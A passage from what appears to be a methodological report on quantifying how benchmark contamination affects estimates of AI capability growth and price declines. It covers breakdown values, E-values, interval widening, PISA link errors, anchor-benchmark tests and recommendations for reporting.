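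Even so, with the normal prior for κ used earlier, the probability that the doubling time is under six months is 94%, or 88% with the larger standard deviation of 0.08. A forecaster can reasonably call the claim likely, but can't say the data establish it at the 95% level.

The breakdown values depend heavily on how strong the claim is:

| Claim about the doubling time | Growth needed | Breakdown value, point estimate | Breakdown value, confidence limit |
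|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 months | 0.451 | 0.099 | Fails without any drift |
| Under 6 months | 0.376 | 0.174 | 0.064 |
| Under 7 months | 0.322 | 0.228 | 0.118 |
| Under 12 months | 0.188 | 0.362 | 0.252 |

The conclusion "under 7 months" holds across nearly the whole range of plausible drift, even at the confidence limit, and "under 12 months" holds across twice that range. Contamination of the size the evidence suggests therefore matters for fine distinctions between fast rates, but it can't turn the measured trend into a slow one.

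The breakdown value is also an estimate. It is the measured rate minus a constant, so it has the same standard error of 0.056, and its 95% interval runs from 0.064 to 0.284. Masten and Poirier recommend a one-sided limit, because finding assumptions under which the conclusion is safe requires only a lower limit. A one-sided 95% limit uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives 0.082. An analyst should choose between the two before seeing the result, since 0.082 leaves a wider margin above a central estimate of 0.06 than 0.064 does.

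### Contamination as a share of measured growth

A drift of 0.174 capability units a year is hard to judge, so it may be easier to think about the share of measured growth that is inflation. If that share is s, the true growth rate is (1 − s) times the measured rate, and therefore

true doubling time = measured doubling time / (1 − s)

| Share of measured growth that is inflation | κ, units a year | True doubling time, months |
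|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 0.055 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| 32% | 0.174 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 8.2 |

If 10% of measured progress is inflation, the doubling time is about half a month longer. Raising that share from 25% to 50% adds 2.7 months. The doubling time would double only if half of all measured progress were inflation.

Rearranging the formula gives the breakdown share directly:

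breakdown share = 1 − measured doubling time / threshold

This version needs no capability scale, so it also works for METR's time horizons. With a threshold of six months, their doubling time of 131 days gives a breakdown share of 28%, and the upper limit of 161 days gives 12%. The same calculation gives 32% and 15% for the running example. The earlier calculation gave 12% instead of 15% for the example's confidence limit because it held the drift fixed in capability units and expressed it as a share of the central estimate, 0.55. Here the drift is a share of the growth rate at the limit, 0.44. Either convention is acceptable if the analyst states which one they used.

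### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

The bent trend line of Ho and colleagues rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. The natural threshold is a ratio of 1, which would mean no acceleration.

If earlier growth was free of drift, a drift of 0.689 − 0.352 = 0.337 units a year after the break would erase the acceleration. That is 49% of the later growth and nearly three times the top of the range for κ. By October 2025 it would have added about 0.5 units of inflation, almost the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Less drift would overturn the claim that progress became at least 1.5 times as fast. That claim requires later growth of at least 1.5 × 0.352 = 0.528 units a year, so its breakdown value is 0.161, or 23% of the later growth.

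Only extra drift after the break counts against the acceleration. If κ was 0.06 throughout, the two rates become 0.292 and 0.629, and their ratio rises to 2.15. Steady drift therefore makes the acceleration look smaller in relative terms than it was, although the difference between the two rates stays the same. To argue that contamination produced the acceleration, a critic needs evidence that contamination grew much faster after early 2024 than before.

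This claim probably has a bigger weakness than contamination. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on synthetic data in which progress did not accelerate, and it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would raise a 50% prior probability of acceleration to only 72%. The 2024 result also fell just short of their threshold ratio of 2. With data from before 2023 included, the ratio was about 1.7, and extra drift equal to 41% of the later growth would erase the acceleration.

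Ho and colleagues did not publish standard errors for the two slopes, so there is no breakdown value for a confidence limit. Someone could calculate one by bootstrapping the fit, if each round also re-estimates the date of the bend. Fixing the date at April 2024 would ignore that the method searched for the best-fitting date.

Ho and colleagues cite supporting evidence from METR's original time-horizon paper, which found that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. Agreement between two separate measures would normally strengthen the case, but the same measurement artefact may affect both.

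Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mainly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which arrived later that year, are especially good at these. A capability index built from such benchmarks gives more weight to what the newest models do best, so its growth can speed up even if progress across a fixed mix of skills stays steady. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, which can have a similar effect. To complete a long task, a model must get many steps in a row right. If its reliability per step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 54%. Steady improvement can therefore look faster once models move from the short tasks to the long ones, as frontier models did around 2024.

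This argument shows that the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but the acceleration may still be real. Nobody has measured how much of either bend the artefact explains. The breakdown value of 0.337 a year is the total extra bias, from any source, needed to erase the acceleration. If the changing mix of benchmarks contributed 0.15 a year, contamination would need to add only about 0.19.

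The same arithmetic applies to METR's November estimate of the latest speed-up, which was a factor of about 2, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the earlier growth was free of contamination, inflation would have to make up half of the recent growth to erase a twofold speed-up, but only 23% to erase a 1.3-fold one.

### Smoking, breastfeeding and E-values

Breakdown values come from a tradition in medicine and economics, where researchers worry about *confounders*, outside factors that influence both a supposed cause and its effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, calls a 1959 study of smoking the first and arguably most successful application of this approach. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In the 1959 study, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues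 calculated that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the association fully, which most experts found implausible.

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) turned this reasoning into a standard statistic, the *E-value*. The E-value is the minimum strength of association that a confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed effect.

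Their main example is a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who were exclusively breastfed, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The study had adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. Let a be the factor by which smoking raises the risk of death, and b the factor by which it is more common among mothers who don't breastfeed. Confounding can then inflate the observed ratio by at most

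ab / (a + b − 1)

With a = 4 and b = 2, this is 1.6, and dividing by it leaves a ratio of 2.4, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.4. Smoking of that strength would not explain the result. To get a single number, VanderWeele and Ding set both factors equal to E and ask when the bias equals the whole observed ratio, RR:

E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and therefore E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a ratio of 3.9, E is about 7.3. For the confidence limit of 1.8, it is 3.0.

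Analysts can also report one value for the estimate and another for the confidence limit when they study growth rates. They can choose the threshold too, since VanderWeele and Ding note that the method can be used to find the confounding needed to move an estimate to any value, not just to zero effect.

Their other examples show why a small p-value can't replace an E-value. Breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukemia, with a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The association with ovarian cancer in mothers had a larger p-value, 0.006, but a higher E-value, 3.4. The leukemia association had stronger statistical support, but weaker confounding could account for it. Likewise, ten times as many AI models would raise the six-month claim's breakdown value at the confidence limit from 0.064 to about 0.14. If the measured rate stayed at 0.55, no amount of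 data of the same kind would raise it above 0.174.

A drift of 0.174 always lowers the growth rate by 0.174. This makes it a more definite threshold than the E-value, because a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain away an effect but might not, for example if the confounder is rare.

### Robustness values

The counterpart for linear regression in economics and political science is the *robustness value*, which Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed in 2020. It is the share of unexplained variation that an omitted variable would have to account for, the same share in both the treatment and the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) also describes their more extreme scenario, in which the omitted variable explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. To bring the estimate to zero, it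 then has to explain a share of the treatment's remaining variation equal to the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the treatment explains.

Robustness values also work with thresholds other than zero. *Long Story Short* (2021) examines how strongly demand responds to price and calculates how much confounding would make its bounds include either a very strong response or none at all. At the 5% confidence level, only 1% to 2% is enough, depending on the model. According to the paper, variation in people's true incomes could plausibly exceed this and overturn the results.

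A share of measured growth is a better unit for contamination drift than a share of variation, because it refers to the slope itself. Steady drift changes the slope without adding scatter around the trend, so an analyst who finds very little unexplained variation might wrongly conclude that there was little room for bias.

### Two doubts at once

A single breakdown value is valid only if the rest of the analysis is right. Masten and Poirier extend it to two assumptions by drawing a *breakdown frontier*, a curve through the weakest combinations of assumptions that still support the conclusion. They call the area under the curve the robust region. Outside this region, the evidence is inconclusive, but the conclusion may still be true.

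For the six-month claim, the second assumption could be the conversion from capability scores to time horizons, which has a slope of 3.69. Fithian's work on task difficulty suggests that this slope may be too steep for tasks longer than 30 minutes. If the true slope is lower by a fraction q, the claim holds only if growth exceeds 0.376/(1 − q).

| Reduction in the conversion slope | Growth needed | Breakdown value, point estimate | Breakdown value, confidence limit |
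|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.376 | 0.174 | 0.064 |
| 10% | 0.417 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| 20% | 0.470 | 0.080 | Fails without any drift |
| 30% | 0.537 | 0.013 | Fails without any drift |

The third column shows the combinations of drift and slope reduction at which the point estimate no longer supports the conclusion. A drift of 0.12 and a 20% reduction in the slope overturn the conclusion together, but neither does so alone. Checking one assumption at a time, as most robustness sections do, would miss this.

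Another frontier helps when readers disagree about which benchmarks are clean. If the benchmarks whose results developers report have 63% of the weight, the claim's point estimate fails when

0.63 × drift on reported benchmarks + 0.37 × drift on the others = 0.174

If the unreported benchmarks are clean, drift on the reported ones must reach 0.28 units a year to overturn the conclusion. If drift on the unreported benchmarks is 0.10, then 0.22 on the reported ones is enough. Readers can find the threshold on this line that matches how much they trust the unreported benchmarks.

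Masten and Poirier applied their method to a study of how being a child soldier affected later wages in Uganda. Weak enough conclusions still held when both assumptions failed to some degree. Some stronger conclusions held under fairly large failures of one assumption but were more sensitive to the other. Masten and Poirier's frontiers shrink as the conclusion gets stronger, just as breakdown values fall when the doubling-time threshold moves from twelve months to six.

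### Do the numbers mean anything without a scale?

Critics object that a breakdown value can look reassuring when nobody knows what counts as a large one. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, reviewed 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. If authors nearly always find their own results robust, they may be reporting the statistic without using it to test their conclusions.

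VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accepted much of this. They noted that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate, not for the confidence limit. Among the studies that judged confounding unlikely to matter, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence interval, which means the interval included the null value even without any confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur also suspected that researchers calculate E-values more often when they expect large ones. But of 69 comparison papers without E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

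They have never offered universal cut-offs for what counts as a large or small E-value, because the answer depends on the subject and on which confounders a study has already adjusted for. They recommend naming specific suspected confounders and comparing the E-value with the measured strength of known ones. *Challenges in Statistics* gives an example in which an estimate would hold even with an unknown confounder twice as strong as a person's sex. The review still describes judging plausibility as one of the hardest parts.

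Economists have found related problems. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) reports a breakdown point that rises from about 3% to 54% once the analysis also limits how strongly omitted variables can affect the outcome. Whether readers consider such a result robust can depend on the cut-off they use. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many ways to measure the same threat, and proposes formal criteria for choosing among them. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) finds that the values of improved measures can still be hard to reason about.

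For contamination, it is best to express the breakdown value in units that someone has measured, as the table does for the six-month claim. The third row assumes that inflation started from zero and grew for two years, and the last row uses a benchmark slope of 2.

| Unit | Point estimate fails at | Confidence limit fails at | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, capability units a year | 0.174 | 0.064 | 0.06, with a range of 0 to 0.12 |
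| Share of measured growth | 32% | 12% | 11%, from the central estimate |
| Inflation after two years, capability units | 0.35 | 0.13 | A gap of 0.12 between reported and unreported benchmarks |
| Inflated score of a model that should get 50% | 67% | 56% | Drops of 13 and 16 points on altered DeepSWE tasks |

The first three rows all rely on the same noisy gap, so they aren't independent comparisons. The last row uses separate evidence and makes the six-month claim look less secure. A gain of 17 points on one benchmark is not far from what the altered coding tasks suggest for two recent models. But gains of that size would overturn the point estimate only if they appeared across the whole set of benchmarks and were absent from models two years older. The drops on the altered tasks could also be partly due to those tasks being harder.

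Comparisons with measured bias are limited because the bias researchers can observe may not resemble the bias they can't, a problem *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* also discusses. The gap between reported and unreported benchmarks doesn't capture inflation common to both, so a breakdown value three times that gap is reassuring only to the extent that readers believe the shared inflation is small.

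VanderWeele and Ding point out that if two studies have the same E-value, the one that controlled for more is harder to overturn. Similarly, a breakdown value of 0.174 would be more convincing if it came from private benchmarks and audited training data than from public tests. An analyst who has already subtracted a drift of 0.06 should report the remaining margin of 0.114 as *additional* drift, because comparing that margin with the full central estimate would count the same contamination twice.

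Selective reporting is harder to prevent, because the choice of threshold can determine whether a conclusion looks robust. At the confidence limit, the breakdown value for "under seven months" is nearly twice the central estimate of κ, while the value for "under six months" is barely above it. Forecasters have less room to choose the answer if they fix the claim before calculating or report breakdown values for several thresholds.

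## How much wider the intervals become

In the running example, uncertainty about contamination drift widens the 95% interval for the growth rate by a third to a half and makes the interval for the doubling time about twice as wide. Every row below starts from the same measured rate of 0.55 capability units a year.

| Treatment of the drift, κ | Growth rate, units a year | Width | Doubling time, months | Width | All under six months? |
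|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.44 to 0.66 | 0.22 | 3.4 to 5.1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Plug-in correction of 0.06 | 0.38 to 0.60 | 0.22 | 3.8 to 5.9 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Bayesian model, normal prior | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.30 | 3.5 to 6.6 | 3.1 | No |
| Imbens–Manski interval, κ from 0 to 0.12 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.30 | 3.5 to 6.7 | 3.2 | No |
| Outer bounds, κ from 0 to 0.12 | 0.32 to 0.66 | 0.34 | 3.4 to 7.0 | 3.6 | No |

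Only the uncorrected and plug-in intervals, which treat κ as known, support the claim that the doubling time is under six months. The slowest doubling time in the plug-in interval is just under six months, and a standard error of 0.016 in κ, a third of the one in the example, would push it over. The breakdown approach has no row because it produces a threshold instead of an interval, but it also casts doubt on the claim, since a drift of 0.064 is enough to overturn it at the lower confidence limit.

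The interval widens toward slower growth. The slow end of the Bayesian interval is 0.10 lower than that of the uncorrected one, while the fast end is only 0.02 lower. Subtracting the expected drift lowers both ends by 0.06, and uncertainty about the drift moves each end outward by another 0.04, so the two effects add up at the slow end and mostly cancel at the fast end. A forecaster worried about contamination therefore has little reason to change the fastest plausible rate, but should take slower rates more seriously.

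The Bayesian and Imbens–Manski intervals agree only because of the inputs chosen. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 0.10 would give a Bayesian interval of 0.27 to 0.71. Doubling the range for κ to 0–0.24 would give an Imbens–Manski interval of 0.22 to 0.64. These intervals differ because the wider prior allows for both less and more inflation, while the wider range allows only for more.

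### Sampling error shrinks but shared drift does not

As with the plug-in correction, allowing for an independent error in κ makes the interval √(1 + k²) times as wide, where k is the standard error of κ divided by the standard error of the slope. The same rule can be used to decide which kind of evidence is worth collecting.

| k | Width relative to an interval that treats κ as known | Narrowing if κ became known exactly | Narrowing if sampling error vanished |
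|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 11% | 55% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 55% | 11% |

In the running example, k is 0.89, so better evidence on contamination and more models would help about equally. But four times as many models over the same period would halve the standard error of the slope and double k to about 1.8. The correct interval would then extend 0.11 to each side of the estimate instead of 0.15, and most of the remaining variance would come from κ.

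The same thing happens in medicine. *KoMbine* (Roskes, 2025) discusses Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of patients who survive over time. The error bands around these curves usually include only the error that comes from having a limited number of patients. As studies grow, that error stops dominating, and the errors left out of the bands matter more.

A longer period helps more than extra models do. If developers keep releasing models at the same pace, doubling the period doubles the number of models and spreads them over twice the time, so the standard error of the slope falls by a factor of 2.8. The standard error of κ halves, because the analyst divides the same uncertain gap by twice as many years. The correct interval would extend only 0.06 to each side, although k would rise to 1.3. This assumes that growth and drift both stay steady throughout, which is less plausible over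 a longer period.

### The same problem in school tests

Education researchers have dealt with shared error in trends for decades. PISA tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries every few years, and it puts the results of different years on one scale with the help of questions that appear in both tests. If those common questions happen to become easier or harder for reasons unrelated to ability, every country's trend is off. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the remedy, which is to add a *link error* to the standard error of every change:

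standard error of change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two national averages. The link error for reading between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points, on a scale where students' scores originally had a standard deviation of 100. If each national average has a standard error of 2.5 points, the change between them has a standard error of 3.5 without the link error and 5.3 with it, so the interval becomes 1.5 times as wide. Testing every student in a country would not remove the link error, so a change of seven points still would not be statistically significant.

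The same link error applies to all countries, so it cancels when the OECD compares boys with girls within one test. Drift similarly cancels when a forecaster compares two groups of models with the same release dates and inflation.

*The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education* (Monseur and Berezner, 2007) describes an analysis of American reading tests from 1988 in which the decline in nine-year-olds' average score was about three standard errors without the link error and only one with it. On average, linking accounted for about 90% of the total error variance. This corresponds to a k of 3 and an interval 3.2 times as wide, which fits the drop from three standard errors to one.

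The IEA, another organization that runs international surveys, left the link error out of its trends. Its mathematics tests showed a significant rise of 9 points for Cyprus between 1995 and 1999, followed by a significant fall of 17 points by 2003. Monseur and Berezner think this could reflect a real change or some disruption during testing, but could also come from the choice of common questions.

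PISA underestimated its early link errors because it treated related questions as independent. The 2000 and 2003 reading tests shared 28 questions, but these belonged to only eight texts. When Monseur and Berezner accounted for this grouping, the link error rose from 0.041 to 0.062 on the scale of question difficulty. An analyst who assumes that each AI benchmark drifts independently makes the same mistake.

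The method can't detect a change shared by all the common questions, and this limitation matters even more for contamination. To calculate the link error in 2003, PISA's analysts centered the difficulties of the common questions in each year and then measured how much individual questions had moved. Centering removes any shared change, so the link error would have been no larger if every common question had leaked equally. A link error measured this way widens the interval to account for uneven changes between questions, but it can't correct for a shared drift.

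### Why doubling times widen more than growth rates

If the interval for the growth rate runs from a to b, the interval for the doubling time runs from 2.254/b to 2.254/a. Its width in months is

2.254 × (b − a) / (ab)

The numerator grows with the width of the growth interval. The denominator shrinks when the interval moves toward zero or widens around the same center. The Bayesian interval has a numerator 1.34 times as large as the uncorrected interval's and a denominator smaller by a factor of 1.33, so the doubling-time interval is about 1.8 times as wide.

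Most of the widening is at the slow end. Lowering growth by 0.01 units a year adds 0.06 months to the doubling time at the fast end of the Bayesian interval and 0.2 months at the slow end.

A forecaster can avoid the difference by dividing the upper end of the interval by the lower end, which gives the same ratio for growth rates and for months. The ratio is 1.5 for the uncorrected interval and 1.9 for the Bayesian one.

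Many researchers convert a standard error with a straight-line approximation, called the *delta method*, and then add and subtract the same amount, which hides the asymmetry. For the Bayesian result, this gives 4.6 ± 1.4 months, or 3.2 to 6.0. The upper end is 5.98 before rounding, so this interval would appear to confirm a doubling time under six months. Converting the ends of the growth interval instead gives 3.5 to 6.6 months, which extends past six months.

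The shortcut gets worse as the growth rate becomes less certain. In the next table, the central growth rate stays at 0.49 and only the standard error of κ increases.

| Standard error of κ | Growth rate, units a year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 3.5 to 6.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.71 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 to 0.80 | 2.8 to 12.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.90 | 2.5 to 27 |
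| 0.25 | −0.01 to 0.99 | 2.3 to no upper limit |

In the last row, the growth interval includes zero. A capability that doesn't grow never doubles, so the doubling time has no finite upper limit. The interval also includes slow decline, in which the time horizon takes at least 15 years to halve.

In *Ratios*, a guide for researchers who divide one measurement by another, Franz (2007) explains why this is unavoidable. When the interval for the denominator includes zero, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, and the correct confidence interval is unbounded. Any method that always produces a finite interval, such as the delta method or an ordinary bootstrap of the ratio, can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Reporting a doubling time only when its interval is finite doesn't help, because the reported intervals can then contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

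When doubling times are simulated with a standard error of 0.20 for κ, about one draw in a hundred has a negative growth rate and therefore a negative doubling time. Sorting the draws by doubling time would put these cases next to the shortest doubling times, although they belong beyond the longest. Sorting by growth rate, taking the middle 95% and then converting the endpoints to doubling times avoids this error.

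The average of the simulated doubling times is also a poor summary. Franz points out that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value, so the average doesn't converge however many draws the analyst takes. In practice this matters little when the growth rate is more than six standard errors from zero, as in the Bayesian result, but converting the median growth rate to a doubling time is safe in either case.

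### A price index built on a capability scale

The running example assumes a drift. *The Price of Intelligence* allows a test on real data because it estimates the yearly fall in quality-adjusted AI prices both with and without benchmarks that may be contaminated.

The simplest price index follows each model's own price. Prices measured this way fell by about 7% a year (0.07 on a logarithmic scale) from January 2025 to July 2026. But developers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. They release a better one at a similar price, and this index misses that improvement.

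A *hedonic index* compares prices at equal quality instead. For each model and month, the paper fits

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + noise

Here β is the *price gradient*, the increase in log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The month effect shows how prices move at a fixed level of capability. Over a given period, the quality-adjusted fall in price is

β × (gain in average capability) − (rise in average log price)

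The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, so the quality-adjusted fall comes entirely from the capability term. This makes the index sensitive to any error in the capability scale.

### Three treatments of measurement error

The capability of each model is an estimate, and the paper handles its error in three ways.

The *point estimate* treatment uses each capability score as if it were exact. With all benchmarks included, it gives a price decline of 0.89 a year, or 59%.

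*Regression calibration* replaces each score with the expected true capability, given the score and its error. In the main version, this pulls a model's score toward the average for models that first appeared in the price data in the same month. The model keeps a share of its distance from that average equal to

variance of true capability / (variance of true capability + squared standard error of the model's score)

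If the squared standard error is a third of the variance of true capability, a model's estimate keeps 75% of its distance from the average. The estimate for a poorly measured model moves further toward the average. This adjustment gives a decline of 0.75 a year.

*Plausible values* are random draws from the range of capabilities that a model's benchmark scores allow. The paper takes 20 draws for each model, calculates the whole index 20 times and averages the results. The total variance is the average variance within a draw plus 1.05 times the variance between draws, where the extra 5% allows for having only 20 draws. This treatment, chosen in advance, gives a decline of 0.51 a year, or 40%.

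Plausible values carry measurement error into the interval, but here they also bias the estimate. The draws use only benchmark scores, not prices, so each one shifts models randomly along the capability axis. This weakens the estimated relationship between capability and price, reducing the price gradient to 0.61 of its value under the point estimate.

PISA uses plausible values too, with ten draws for each student in 2022, but its statistical model also includes nearly all the answers from the student questionnaire (OECD, *PISA 2022 Technical Report*, 2023). This reduces the risk of the same flattening when researchers relate achievement to those answers. The equivalent here would be to include price when drawing capability values.

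Regression calibration slowed the estimated price decline from 0.89 to 0.75, the opposite of the expected effect. Random error in a predictor normally flattens its slope, so correcting for the error should make the slope steeper and the decline faster. The result suggests that the errors don't meet the method's assumptions, perhaps because the worst-measured models also tend to be the weakest. The author doesn't know which of the three treatments is correct for these data.

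This kind of bias is less of a concern for a growth rate, where capability is the outcome and the predictor is release date, which is known exactly. Random errors in capability then widen the interval without flattening the trend. But Ho and colleagues used capability as the predictor when they fitted the slope of 3.69 that converts capability to time horizons, so random errors in their scores could have made that slope too shallow.

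### The test that flagged six benchmarks

The capability scale depends on ten *anchor* benchmarks. The paper fits these first and then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed, so that they connect older models with newer ones. If an anchor is contaminated, the error spreads to the rest of the scale.

The author tested the anchors for *differential functioning*, a term from educational testing. A question functions differently if two groups of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. Applied to benchmarks, the test adds a shift, γ, for models from later years:

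logit(score) = a(capability − difficulty − γ) + noise

γ is zero for models from earlier years. A negative γ means that later models score higher on this benchmark than their overall capability predicts, as they would if its questions had leaked. The inflation term δ equals −aγ.

Benchmarks close to saturation could cause a false positive, because equal gains in capability raise scores less near 100%, and later models are more often in that range. The author therefore allowed for a curved relationship between capability and score before testing for a shift between years.

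This test flagged six of the nine anchors that had enough data, including MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and WinoGrande. WinoGrande sets the units of the scale that Ho and colleagues use. Like other comparisons between benchmarks, the test can't detect drift shared by every anchor.

As noted earlier, removing these six barely changes the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998). It lowers the estimated price decline under all three treatments, though by different amounts:

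| Treatment of measurement error | Yearly price decline, all ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

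The declines are in logs, with 95% intervals. Removing the six anchors roughly halved the rate under regression calibration and the point estimate. Under plausible values, the difference was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because plausible values had already flattened the price gradient, so removing the anchors flattened it less.

The three treatments of measurement error give similar rates once the flagged anchors are removed, from 0.34 to 0.38 instead of 0.51 to 0.89. Much of their apparent disagreement therefore depended on which benchmarks were in the scale.

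### Why the ranking did not protect the rate

A ranking does not show how far apart models are in capability. For three models released a year apart, capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same order as scores of 1, 1.5 and 2, but imply twice the growth rate.

The distances affect the price index through the price gradient, which is the change in log price per standard deviation of capability. Under the point estimate, removing the six anchors cut the median gradient from 1.00 to 0.48. The average capability of models on sale still rose by about the same amount, but each unit of that rise corresponded to a much smaller price difference.

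The intervals for the individual rates barely reflect this. For the point estimate and regression calibration, they include only the error from the limited sample of prices. The author calibrated the capabilities once, before the bootstrap, so these intervals leave out uncertainty in the calibration, as they would with a plug-in correction calculated outside the bootstrap loop. Removing the flagged anchors lowered the point-estimate rate by more than three times its standard error.

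The plausible-value interval includes measurement error, but that error added very little to its width. In the first version of the index, differences between draws accounted for a median of 4.9% of the variance of a monthly price movement, which makes an interval only 2.5% wider. The choice of treatment and the choice of anchors had much larger effects, and no single interval covers them. An interval containing all six intervals in the table would run from −0.17 to 1.19, 1.7 times as wide as the one from the treatment chosen in advance. It has no exact confidence level, but it represents the remaining uncertainty more fairly.

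The intervals in the last column need a different calculation because the two point-estimate rates come from the same prices and so have correlated errors. Wrongly treating the errors as independent would give the difference of 0.51 an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.96. The author recalculated both rates in each bootstrap round and took their difference, which gave 0.30 to 0.74. Anyone who compares a growth rate with and without suspect benchmarks should do the same.

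A mistake in the first version of the paper shows that contamination isn't the only such risk. That version reported a decline of 0.73 a year, using data up to August 2026. August was the only month with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived ones, and nearly all the listings in the data changed as a result. The index fell sharply, although the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Ending the series in July lowered the rate of decline to 0.51 a year.

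### How far the result applies to capability growth

The index measures a price decline, so the fall from 0.89 to 0.38 is not an estimate of how much contamination inflates capability growth. Removing the six flagged anchors hardly changed measured capability. Under the point estimate, average capability rose by 1.48 standard deviations over the 18 months with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without those six.

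That stability is only partly reassuring. An error that stretches the whole scale increases the gain and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so it doesn't show up when gains are expressed in standard deviations. Capability also rises closely with release date in these data, so a steady drift would increase both the gain and the standard deviation. Testing whether removing the anchors changes a growth rate like the one in the running example would require fitting the trend for frontier models on both scales, in common units.

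The flags may also have causes other than contamination, such as the uneven gains of reasoning models or differences in who reported the scores. Developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchors but only 19% of those on other benchmarks, and they may test their models under more favorable conditions than outside evaluators do.

The lower rates in the table come from a different set of benchmarks, but the four anchors left in that set may still be contaminated. The author had originally planned to test for contamination by comparing models released before and after each benchmark, which was possible for only three anchors: WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons. This test flagged all three, but they stayed in the reduced scale because the author used the test by calendar year to choose which anchors to exclude.

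## Reporting an AI trend with its contamination uncertainty

Before publishing a trend, a forecaster should check whether the forecast needs a contamination correction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a January forecast of METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with 15 at the 20th percentile and 40 at the 80th. The forecast is of METR's measurement, including any inflation in it, so subtracting that inflation would be a mistake. The correction is appropriate when forecasting what AI can do on new tasks.

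### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the forecaster knows about the drift.

| Evidence on the drift | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A measured gap with a standard error | Subtract the drift and add its variance, or fit a Bayesian model | One gap doesn't show how fast inflation grew |
| Expert judgement only | Bayesian model with that judgement as the prior | Growth data can't correct a bad prior |
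| A range only | Bounds with an Imbens–Manski interval | The true drift may lie outside the range |
| One claim to defend | Breakdown value | The forecaster can choose an easy claim |

When the contamination gap has been measured and its drift is the same for all benchmarks, it is enough to add the variance of the drift to the variance of the slope. A full Bayesian model is worth using when drift differs between benchmarks or many scores are missing. A plug-in correction, which treats the estimated drift as exact, is acceptable only when the drift's standard error is at most a third of the slope's.

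Experts should give at least two points of a distribution, because a best guess alone can't widen an interval. Suppose an expert thinks the drift is equally likely to be above or below 0.05 units a year and has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.15. The matching normal distribution has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10/1.28 = 0.078. In the running example, the growth rate becomes 0.50, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.69.

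If two experts disagree, the forecaster should mix their distributions. If one expects a drift of 0.02 and the other 0.12, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, an equal mixture has a standard deviation of 0.058. Averaging the two opinions as if they were independent measurements would give a standard deviation of 0.021, which is lower than either expert's own despite their disagreement.

A forecaster who has only a range should not turn it into a uniform prior unless values in the middle seem as likely as values near the ends. A breakdown value takes one subtraction to compute and can be used with any of the other methods, so there is little reason to leave it out.

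### What to print

1. The uncorrected rate and its interval, with the period and the errors that the interval covers. The period can matter more than anything else. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 for those since 2023 and 89 for those since 2024.
2. A second interval that includes contamination, at the same confidence level as the first.
3. The assumed drift, its standard error or range, and its source. Readers need enough detail to substitute their own value. If the source is a count of exposed tasks, name the version of the test. Witkin cites a figure of about 34% of HCAST tasks with public solutions, while METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its current suite, or 18%. The two figures refer to different sets of tasks.
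4. The breakdown value for the headline claim, both for the estimate and for the confidence limit.
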